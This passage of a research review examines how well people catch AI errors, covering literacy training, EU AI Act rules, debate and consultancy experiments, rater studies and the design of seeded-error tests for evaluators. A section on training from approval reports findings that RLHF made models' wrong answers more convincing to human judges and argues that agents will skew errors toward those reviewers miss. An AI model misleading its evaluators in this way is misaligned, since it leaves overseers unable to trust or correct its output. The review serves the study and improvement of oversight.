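The third problem was that the earlier experiment measured success by whether people answered correctly. Someone who learns that a model is unreliable on a subject may rightly ignore its answer but still get the question wrong because they don't know the subject either. Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether people could predict when the model would fail. They recruited 20 people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and asked them whether they would use the AI for each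 of 20 questions. The participants then studied the descriptions from 2023 and went through the same questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). But the results varied greatly by subject, as these examples show.

| Subject of question | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
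| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons specifically mentioned every exam subject on which people improved except one. On the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions from the lessons to questions that didn't fit them. Teaching people about a real AI weakness can therefore do harm if they misjudge where it applies.

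The experiment had no group that answered twice without the lessons, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the same questions again. An overall prediction score also doesn't separate correctly spotting errors from raising false alarms, so if the model got most of the questions wrong, a general increase in suspicion would have raised the score. And deciding whether to use a model is easier than finding an error in a page it has already written.

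People without graduate-level training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people less familiar with language models have more to gain from teaching. This is plausible, but a result from 20 participants is only weak evidence for it.

### A workshop for school students

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical course at a French middle school. Of the 116 students in the analysis, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They had also practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their instructions to it. Two days later, these students and the other 40 worked through six science problems with a chatbot's help.

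Each problem came with a suggested prompt to type into the chatbot. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the students didn't know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, then ask follow-up questions.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete prompts rejected | 48.5% | 33.3% |
| Complete prompts rejected | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Sensitivity to incomplete prompts, d′ | 0.53 | 0.28 |
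| Follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop students rejected clearly more of the bad prompts and only slightly more of the good ones, a more encouraging pattern than in the Estonian trial. But the difference in sensitivity, the ability to tell good prompts from bad, was not significant (p = 0.15). Its 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.59, so the workshop could have had no effect on this ability or improved it a lot. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly helped students act on problems they had noticed.

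A bad prompt is also a fault in the question, not an error in the AI's answer. The students did judge whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The workshop group's judgements depended more than the other group's on whether the prompt was complete, which the researchers interpret as greater accuracy. But this analysis covers only the problems where students used the suggested prompt. The workshop changed how often they did that, so the problems analysed may not be comparable between the two groups.

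The school's timetable, not chance, determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. The researchers also had to exclude 27 workshop students who missed the test. If those students were less motivated than their classmates, their absence would have raised the workshop group's results.

Before the test, all the students filled in a questionnaire about AI. Their answers had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.19) and did not reliably predict how they dealt with the prompts, so a teacher could not have used the questionnaire to find the students who most needed help. It asked about trust in AI and AI's usefulness as well as whether students knew ChatGPT's limits, so it measured more than self-rated AI knowledge.

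### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on training and awareness to make oversight work. Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The legal requirement took effect in February 2025 and national enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), an article by the software company MuchSkills.

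The EU weakened the law shortly before enforcement began. The original text, available in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required organisations that develop or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the preamble, strict obligations would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones in particular.

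Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, override them and remain aware of automation bias. The July regulation did not change this wording, but it allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 and other requirements for some products if laws specific to those products protect people at least as well.

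It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

The trials give little support to the idea that awareness of automation bias prevents it. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but its errors still misled them. Peters and Scharlau found that urging people to be sceptical did not help. Article 14's requirement that overseers understand a system's limits has somewhat better support, provided they learn the weaknesses of the particular system they use. The people who studied GPT-3.5's weak subjects became better at predicting its failures, and the operators who experienced a life-support alarm's silent failures relied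 on it less afterwards.

None of these trials tested whether training staff to a "sufficient" level of general AI literacy helps them catch more errors, so it is unclear whether the weaker Article 4 will make oversight worse. Literacy also has other purposes, such as helping people decide whether to use AI at all. Neither version of the article requires employers to measure how well their staff detect errors. A recruitment agency could train everyone who checks its screening software and see them overrule it more often, without knowing whether the recommendations they overruled were wrong.

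## Can people without expertise supervise a model that knows more than they do?

A recruiter who checks an AI's shortlist can read the applications and form her own view, but people who evaluate a model's answers often can't judge them independently. A company that trains a model to answer questions about surgery can't have a surgeon check every answer, and future models may take on problems that no surgeon could check. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise such models, for example by giving human reviewers an AI critic, as OpenAI did for code reviewers with CriticGPT, or by breaking a task into parts small enough to check.

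The results so far are mixed. Non-experts judge better after hearing two sides of an argument than after hearing one adviser who is wrong half the time. When the model is usually right, people who consult it tend to be about as accurate as the model, and they may get some questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it. None of the experiments described here compares people who know AI well with people who don't.

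### The sandwiching design

To test a method of oversight, researchers need to know which answers are right. In *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (2021), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the model to do a task without expert help, and the experts then score the result. A method that brings non-experts close to expert standard might also work on tasks that have no experts.

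Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using answer keys instead of live experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable model and then answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. People using the model did better than the model alone or people alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

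In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and offered the less encouraging explanation that many participants may have answered the factual questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. On these questions, participants averaged 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none.

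A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without any skill at evaluating arguments. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and the model gets 65% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 30 + 0.65 × 70 = 75.5 correct answers, about ten more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, they get 96.5, a gain of only 1.5. The gain disappears once the model gets right every question the person can answer.

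The number of messages is weak evidence about strategy, because people ask more about questions they find hard. On the story questions, where few participants could have known the answer in advance, longer conversations were not associated with worse results, so cross-examination may have helped there.

### Debate with non-expert judges

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

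Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested the idea with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters argued over questions about a story they could read, while the judge saw only the short quotations they chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argued for an answer that was correct in half the cases.

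Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for a baseline without debate. More capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even when the consultants argued for the wrong answer.

These results show that debate can help a judge who has no reason to trust either side. But a consultant who is wrong half the time is much less reliable than most AI systems people use. If a model chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, a judge who copies it scores 90%, more than the 84% that judges achieved after debates. Debate could still be valuable if it helps people catch the model's errors, but an experiment with a consultant who is wrong half the time doesn't show whether debate would improve on copying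 a more reliable model.

Later research has therefore compared debate with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for whichever answer it chooses. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did this in 2024 with weaker AI models as judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues, reports that debate had no consistent overall advantage in that comparison, but that judges did better with it when the model had chosen the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method beat open consultancy.

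### Measuring what the person adds

A person who copies a model exactly will be as accurate as the model but will never catch an error. To see whether the person adds anything, researchers can calculate two separate accuracies:

q0 = share of questions the person gets right when the model is wrong

q1 = share of questions the person gets right when the model is right

If the model is right with probability *p*, the person's overall accuracy is:

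overall accuracy = p × q1 + (1 − p) × q0

Someone who always copies the model has a q1 of 100%, a q0 of 0% and an overall accuracy of *p*. If a question has two possible answers and the person has seen the model's choice, q0 is the catch rate and 1 − q1 is the false-alarm rate. With more than two answers, q0 can be lower than the catch rate, because a person may reject the model's wrong answer but choose another wrong one.

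### Questioning a chatbot about law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments using two-choice questions on topics that few participants knew: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine (mainly surgery) and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar.

In the chat experiment, 192 people each answered four questions and could chat with GPT-3.5 as much as they liked before giving a final answer. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and they chose each person's four so that the model had been right on exactly three. Half the participants also read the model's best argument for each answer before chatting.

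Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model alone scored 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, so the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, they did help on the questions the model had got wrong.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly, so we estimate q0 at about 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly, which is our estimate of q1. If we treat the model's original answer as the advice they received, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6, similar to that of the programmers who judged AI-written assertions.

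Even this may overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave arguments for the correct answer during the conversation, though it had answered the question wrong earlier. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. Looking for contradictions is useful, but it would fail against a model that is consistently wrong.

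### Why did online research make people surer of wrong answers?

In the research experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to independent sources. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. The researchers told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and asked them not to use other AI systems.

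Half the participants, chosen at random, also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested they research to check its answer. A separate group of ten people did their own research without seeing any AI answers.

| | Share of answers correct | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | |
| GPT-4's answer and own research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, suggested questions and own research | 73% | 6 points |
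| Own research only (ten people, not randomly assigned) | 73% | 12 points |

The suggested questions gave no overall advantage. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, so better questions might have helped more.

The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers also varied much less than those of people who didn't. Two of the ten people without AI got 90% and 88% right, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that AI makes good researchers less accurate. But scores would be this similar if most people who saw the model's answers followed them.

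Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after reading them and more confident still after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

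That reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong, and careful research exposes ten of the errors without casting doubt on any correct answer. Of the remaining 90 answers, 75 are correct, so the researcher's confidence in each should rise from 75% to 83% (75/90), including in the 15 that are wrong.

But average confidence across all the wrong answers should still fall. It would be 0% for the ten that research exposed and 83% for the other 15, an average of 50%, down from 75%. In the experiment, average confidence rose instead. Participants must have taken weak or misleading evidence as support, or started with too little trust in the model and corrected this during the research.

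The finding comes from only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and those may have been unusually hard to research. But confidence in wrong answers also rose among the 39 participants in a later wave, even though they could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research still helped somewhat, since confidence in the model's answers rose less when they were wrong than when they were right.

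The researchers also recorded whether each participant had medical, legal or constructed-language experience. None of these predicted the probability that people assigned to the correct answer. This is only weak evidence that domain expertise doesn't help, because the analysis estimated a single effect for each kind of experience across all four subjects. A lawyer who did very well on contract law but no better than anyone else on surgery and Lojban would show only a small advantage overall.

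### More than 400 raters and eight kinds of question

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Some questions tested factual or cultural knowledge, while others asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan or whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

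In the unassisted condition, raters saw only the question. In the second, they also saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and each with a short argument. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The rater then answered the rest and reviewed the result.

The table compares each kind of assistance with the accuracy of the model that provided it. The q1 figures are calculated from the other published results.

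| | Overall accuracy | q0 (model wrong) | q1 (model right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, scored against Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Unassisted, scored against Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but q0, the share of questions Sonnet got wrong that groups answered correctly, fell by about two fifths with both kinds of assistance. Sonnet alone got about 1,370 of the 3,957 questions wrong. Unassisted groups answered about 500 of those correctly, compared with about 280 for groups that saw its suggestions. But the assisted groups also answered about 190 more questions correctly where Sonnet was right, which made up for most of the loss.

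The unassisted q0 measures how often raters knew or worked out something that the model got wrong. It is not a catch rate, because these raters had no AI answer to accept or reject. The fall in q0 means that the assisted groups supplied fewer of these independent correct answers, which human oversight is supposed to add.

### Did the assistance cause the fall?

The comparisons between conditions are observational because Shi and colleagues ran separate studies for each condition and have no records showing that they assigned people at random. The assisted raters might have been less careful or less able to begin with. Only 11 people answered all the unassisted questions about household robots, while 43 answered the versions that Gemini had broken down.

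A general difference in ability can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. Less able raters should do worse whether the model is right or wrong, but the assisted groups did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. We would expect both results if people moved towards the model's answers.

The results for household robots fit this explanation too. Without help, groups correctly rejected 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans. This fell to 81.2% with help from Sonnet and 84.9% with help from Gemini, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters seem to have become more willing to approve plans in general.

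Showing raters alternatives did not solve the problem. One set of questions asked which of two chatbot replies the original user had preferred. When Sonnet ranked the wrong reply first but also presented the right one, raters who picked one of its suggestions chose the right one only 16% of the time. They couldn't see the ranking or Sonnet's confidence, so its arguments for the wrong reply may have persuaded them.

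The answer key for these questions can also depend on context the raters did not see. In one case, the user had asked about harmful effects of music, and one reply ended by mentioning a film the user had watched. All three unassisted raters chose that reply, as had the user. All three raters who saw Sonnet's argument that the film mention was out of place chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor Sonnet had seen the earlier conversation, so the objection was reasonable given the evidence they had. Shi and colleagues accept that disagreeing with the answer key in such cases does not prove an error of reasoning.

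Gemini's method was supposed to direct people to the parts of a task the model was unsure about. But on the questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

The effects also varied by subject. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions that needed a web search. The versions of the models used for scoring could search the web but the assistants couldn't, so raters may have received worse advice on those questions than the model's score suggests.

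Unassisted non-experts were still right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all 3,957 questions. They also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. Anyone who could always tell whether to believe Sonnet or the unassisted raters would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But it is difficult to tell which source to believe. The researchers tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources, and even the best rule for choosing between sources in each combination averaged 0.3 points worse than always using the better source.

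### When people have few correct answers to lose

An earlier experiment found no such fall in q0. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, with a short explanation of each. They focused on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low.

| | Unassisted | With two suggested answers | Difference (95% interval) |
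|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions), q1 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Model wrong (76 questions), q0 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, because the suggestions helped significantly only when the model was right. But the effects when the model was right and when it was wrong differ by 12.1 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, so the difference could be chance. People's choices are better evidence of overreliance. They adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

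q0 was already very low, which is probably why it did not fall. Unassisted people got fewer than one in five of these questions right, so bad advice could spoil few correct answers, and the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct. The raters in the experiment by Shi and colleagues had nearly twice as many correct answers to lose. The same effect made a computer aid more harmful to skilled mammogram readers than to less skilled ones.

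The researchers also had the model break questions into parts, which helped on some tasks that required looking up several separate facts. But on all three sets of questions about deception, the final answers were right 0% of the time, because the parts covered the topic of each conversation and left out whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

Even the unassisted results may include some help from AI. Xu and colleagues told participants they could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The unassisted condition therefore measures how people perform without the researchers' suggestions, which may not reflect what they know by themselves.

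### The raters already had experience with AI

The participants in these two experiments were not experts in the subjects, but they had some experience with AI. Shi and colleagues recruited "AI taskers" through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Xu and colleagues also used Prolific's AI taskers, choosing those the company had classed as fact checkers, and describe them as having experience in evaluating and testing models.

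People with this kind of AI experience can evidently still follow a model's wrong answers. They might do so less often than newcomers because they have seen many models fail, or more often because they are used to working quickly through AI output. Neither experiment included a group of newcomers. Shi and colleagues report no results by rater background, and Xu and colleagues compare types of assistance and question but not types of rater.

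The other experiments also don't show whether familiarity with AI raises or lowers q0 when the AI knows more than the person, so this remains unknown. The statistical model used by Recchia and colleagues includes experience in medicine, law and constructed languages, but no measure of AI knowledge or use. The debate experiments compared ways of presenting arguments.

### What happens when a model learns from people's approval?

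Training a model on evaluators' judgements discourages answers they reject, so the mistakes they can see disappear faster than those they can't.

To see how this changes the catch rate, suppose evaluators catch 90% of a model's obvious errors and 20% of its subtle ones, and training removes those same shares.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 80 |
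| Errors caught | 110 of 200 | 25 of 90 |
| Catch rate | 55% | 28% |
| Errors that get through | 90 | 65 |

The evaluators are as skilled as before, but their catch rate has halved because most of the remaining errors are subtle. The model has still improved, and fewer errors get past the evaluators. Training on approval does more harm if it also teaches the model to make new mistakes that look right, or if evaluators see so few obvious errors that they stop checking carefully.

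In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. Training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming problems.

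Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply the same concern to plans for AI agents to do much of the research on making AI safe. They argue that training agents to win human approval will skew their mistakes toward those reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Agents may also make mistakes that people would never make and so don't think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test.

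They are particularly concerned about tasks where people's judgement is systematically flawed and there is no clear standard for a good answer, such as deciding how much a set of experiments shows about a model's safety. Several results can support the same wrong conclusion if they share a mistaken assumption. If five independent tests each have a 20% chance of misleading researchers, the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the same flaw underlies all five, the chance is 20%. A reviewer could check each test separately and still miss that they share a flaw.

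Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment. They acknowledge that human research also contains undetected errors and that many of the mistakes current models make are fairly easy to catch. In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but they argue that a wrong conclusion about safety could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

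Training on approval could also make some familiarity with AI less useful. An evaluator who knows that a chatbot invents references will reject answers with invented ones, and training will then make such answers rarer. The model would improve, but the evaluator's experience would be less help in finding the errors that remain. Similarly, the frequent ChatGPT user could recognise AI writing until a newer model stopped using the familiar words.

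## How should evaluators be chosen and tested?

A company can choose people to check its model's answers by their qualifications, their experience with AI, their self-reported knowledge, or how well they do on a test with deliberately planted errors. The test is the best guide if the errors resemble real ones and the company also counts how often people reject correct answers. But a thorough test is expensive, and a short one can screen out only very weak evaluators.

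| Way of choosing | Tasks for which the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Qualifications in the subject | Spotting errors that take specialist knowledge, such as a risk estimate that doesn't fit a scan |
| AI experience | Recognising AI-written text, but not clearly finding faults in code |
| Self-rated AI knowledge | None so far |
| Seeded errors | Tasks close to the one tested |

No experiment described here followed evaluators chosen by testing them on seeded errors to see whether they caught more errors at work. The reason to choose them this way is that the test directly measures the skill the employer wants.

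Even skill at the task is an imperfect guide to how well someone will use an AI's advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with advice from two AI systems, and a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used the advice. Strong teams tended to reject correct advice, weak teams tended to give up correct answers for wrong ones, and middling teams had the best balance. An employer who hired only the strongest people might get evaluators who resist an AI's errors but also reject much of its correct advice.

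Self-ratings can be of some use in predicting performance if they measure the right thing. *XRIndex* describes a questionnaire, developed from a scale of attention to detail, for predicting who will spot threats in X-ray images of baggage. It explained at most 7% of the differences in performance, or a correlation of about 0.26. That could help an airport with thousands of applicants decide whom to test first, but it is too weak to predict much about any one applicant.

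### What a seeded-error test costs

Suppose one candidate catches 40% of errors and another catches 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeded errors each person needs to see is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. In this case, n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170.

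The test also needs correct outputs. Judging 170 correct and 170 incorrect outputs would take about 11 hours at two minutes each, roughly the time programmers spent judging an AI-written assertion. At 50 minutes each, the time OpenAI's contractors typically spent reviewing a piece of code, it would take 283 hours, or seven working weeks.

The 170 errors also have to be independent. Peh and colleagues point out that people's scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks they get. A test made of 170 bugs like the refund defect in the coding-agent experiment would mostly measure whether someone thinks to check refunds.

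Most tests are much shorter. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test in which 124 professional airport screeners viewed 128 images. Half the images contained a prohibited item, but each item appeared twice from different angles, so there were only 32 different items to find.

With 20 seeded errors, the standard error of a 50% catch rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. A candidate who catches 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 28% to 72%. The table shows how often people of different ability would pass if the pass mark were 10 out of 20.

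| True catch rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 55% | 75% |
| 80% | 99.9% |

This short test would exclude nearly everyone who catches only 20% of errors. But it would pass a quarter of the people who catch 40% and fail a quarter of those who catch 55%.

A test with only 20 errors would also overstate the ability of the top scorers, whose results usually reflect luck as well as skill. If candidates' true catch rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, someone who catches 14 of the 20 errors (70%) probably has a true rate of about 59%.

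Employers can reduce the cost by spreading the test over ordinary work. At four seeded errors a week, an evaluator sees 170 in about ten months, and errors remain rare, as they usually are in practice. Many airports do something similar. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into some of the X-rays that screeners see during their shifts. Regulators in many countries require this, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too much.

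### Why the test must count false alarms

Tests of evaluators should count false alarms as well as caught errors. A test that counted only caught errors would reward evaluators for flagging too much. Because most of an AI's outputs are usually correct, even a small increase in the false alarm rate creates a lot of needless work.

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain errors. If the evaluator's catch rate rises from 40% to 55%, they catch seven or eight more errors. If their false-alarm rate also rises from 5% to 10%, they reject about 48 more correct outputs.

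Testers can learn more from each item by asking candidates how much they trust it, not only whether they accept it. Dong and colleagues used such ratings in their teaching-video experiment. A randomly chosen planted error received a lower rating than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure measures how well people distinguish errors from correct scores, regardless of how suspicious they must be before rejecting a score.

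### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

A high score on seeded errors means little if those errors are easier to spot than the ones the AI makes. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that the software used to insert fake threats into airport screening images sometimes produces unrealistic results, with visible editing flaws or threats in implausible positions. Screeners could learn to recognise these signs of editing instead of the threats themselves.

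It is hard to write errors that test reviewers well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first set was too basic, and the models caught the errors easily. Writing better errors often meant deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure, because missing information is harder to notice than incorrect information.

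Planted errors can also be unsuitable for testing evaluators. Dong and colleagues changed 34 of the AI judge's scores but discarded eight of these changes, because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

Peh and colleagues, whose institute is developing a commercial test of AI skills, first tried asking a chatbot to state a falsehood about the test materials. It refused, and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. They now use software to insert errors after the chatbot has replied. In all 15 of their trial runs, the chatbot corrected every planted error when it had both the draft and the source, so a candidate who can use AI during such a test might pass without reading anything.

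The same AI's past mistakes are more realistic. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) suggests reusing errors that people have already corrected. However, an archive of corrected errors leaves out the ones everybody missed. In the earlier example, evaluators catch 90 of an AI's 100 obvious errors and 20 of its 100 subtle ones. A new evaluator with the same ability would catch 77% of the errors in the archive (85 of 110), but only 55% of all the AI's errors.

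To fill this gap, an employer could pay for a much more thorough check of a random sample of approved outputs and add any errors found to the test.

### Three reviewers can share a blind spot

If one evaluator misses half the errors, an employer might hire three. Suppose each catches 50% of errors, wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, and makes mistakes independently of the others. If the employer rejects any output that at least one of them flags, then

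catch rate = 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

The employer could instead reject an output only when at least two reviewers flag it. The table shows the results of each rule for 1,000 outputs with 50 errors.

| Rule | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25 | 95 |
| Any one of three | 44 | 257 |
| At least two of three | 25 | 27 |

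Requiring two flags does not raise the catch rate here, but it removes nearly three quarters of the false alarms. With better reviewers, it also raises the catch rate. If each of the three catches 80% of errors, at least two will flag about 90% of them. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' independent assessments of mammograms and found that majority voting and similar rules detected more cancers than single radiologists and recalled fewer healthy patients.

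These gains depend on reviewers missing different errors. If all three miss the same half, together they still catch only 50%. If instead 30% of errors are invisible to all three, and each reviewer independently catches five in seven of the rest, each still catches 50% overall, but the group catches 68%. Adding more such reviewers could not raise that above 70%.

Reviewers may also try less hard when they share responsibility. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored an automated system with a partner, and expected feedback only on the team's performance, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. Employers who use committees should therefore score each member separately.

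### Should a committee mix different kinds of knowledge?

People with different backgrounds may have different blind spots. An insurance clerk who would think to test a leap-year date might accept an invented reference that a regular chatbot user would check.

Suppose an AI makes 50 errors about the subject and 50 errors typical of AI, such as invented references. A domain expert catches 80% of the subject errors and 20% of the AI-typical ones. An AI specialist does the reverse, and a person who knows neither catches 20% of both. Each person wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, and the employer rejects anything that anyone flags. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, the results are:

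| Committee | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three domain experts | 74 | 27% |
| Two domain experts and an AI specialist | 92 | 27% |
| A domain expert, an AI specialist and a person who knows neither | 87 | 27% |
| A domain expert and an AI specialist | 84 | 19% |

In this example, a panel of three domain experts catches 18 more errors when an AI specialist replaces one of them. When someone who knows neither the domain nor AI joins the pair of specialists, the group catches only three more errors, and its false-alarm rate rises from 19% to 27%. An outsider would be worth including only if they noticed errors that both specialists tend to overlook.

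The case for the AI specialist depends on the assumption that they catch errors the domain experts miss. If the specialist caught only 20% of both kinds of error, a committee of the specialist and two domain experts would catch 73 errors, one fewer than three domain experts would. Experience with AI tools has not been clearly shown to help people find faults in code, so employers should test this assumption before relying on it.

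None of the experiments described here tested such a mixture. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have combined the judgements of doctors with different levels of skill. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that groups reading images of the lower spine beat their best member when the members were similarly accurate, but did worse than their best member when accuracy differed too much. Giving everyone an equal vote can therefore waste an expert's knowledge.

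*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that combined diagnoses from non-specialists were more accurate than those of individual specialists working on cases in their own field. This offers more support for groups without specialists. But the non-specialists had medical training, and the comparison was with one specialist at a time, so the result doesn't show that a committee benefits from people who know nothing about the subject.

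Committee members can judge different things. Gaube and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor an AI system's technical performance while domain experts judge its outputs. Similarly, an AI specialist could check references and look for patterns across many answers, while the domain expert decides whether each answer is right. This division would avoid asking people to vote on matters they can't assess.

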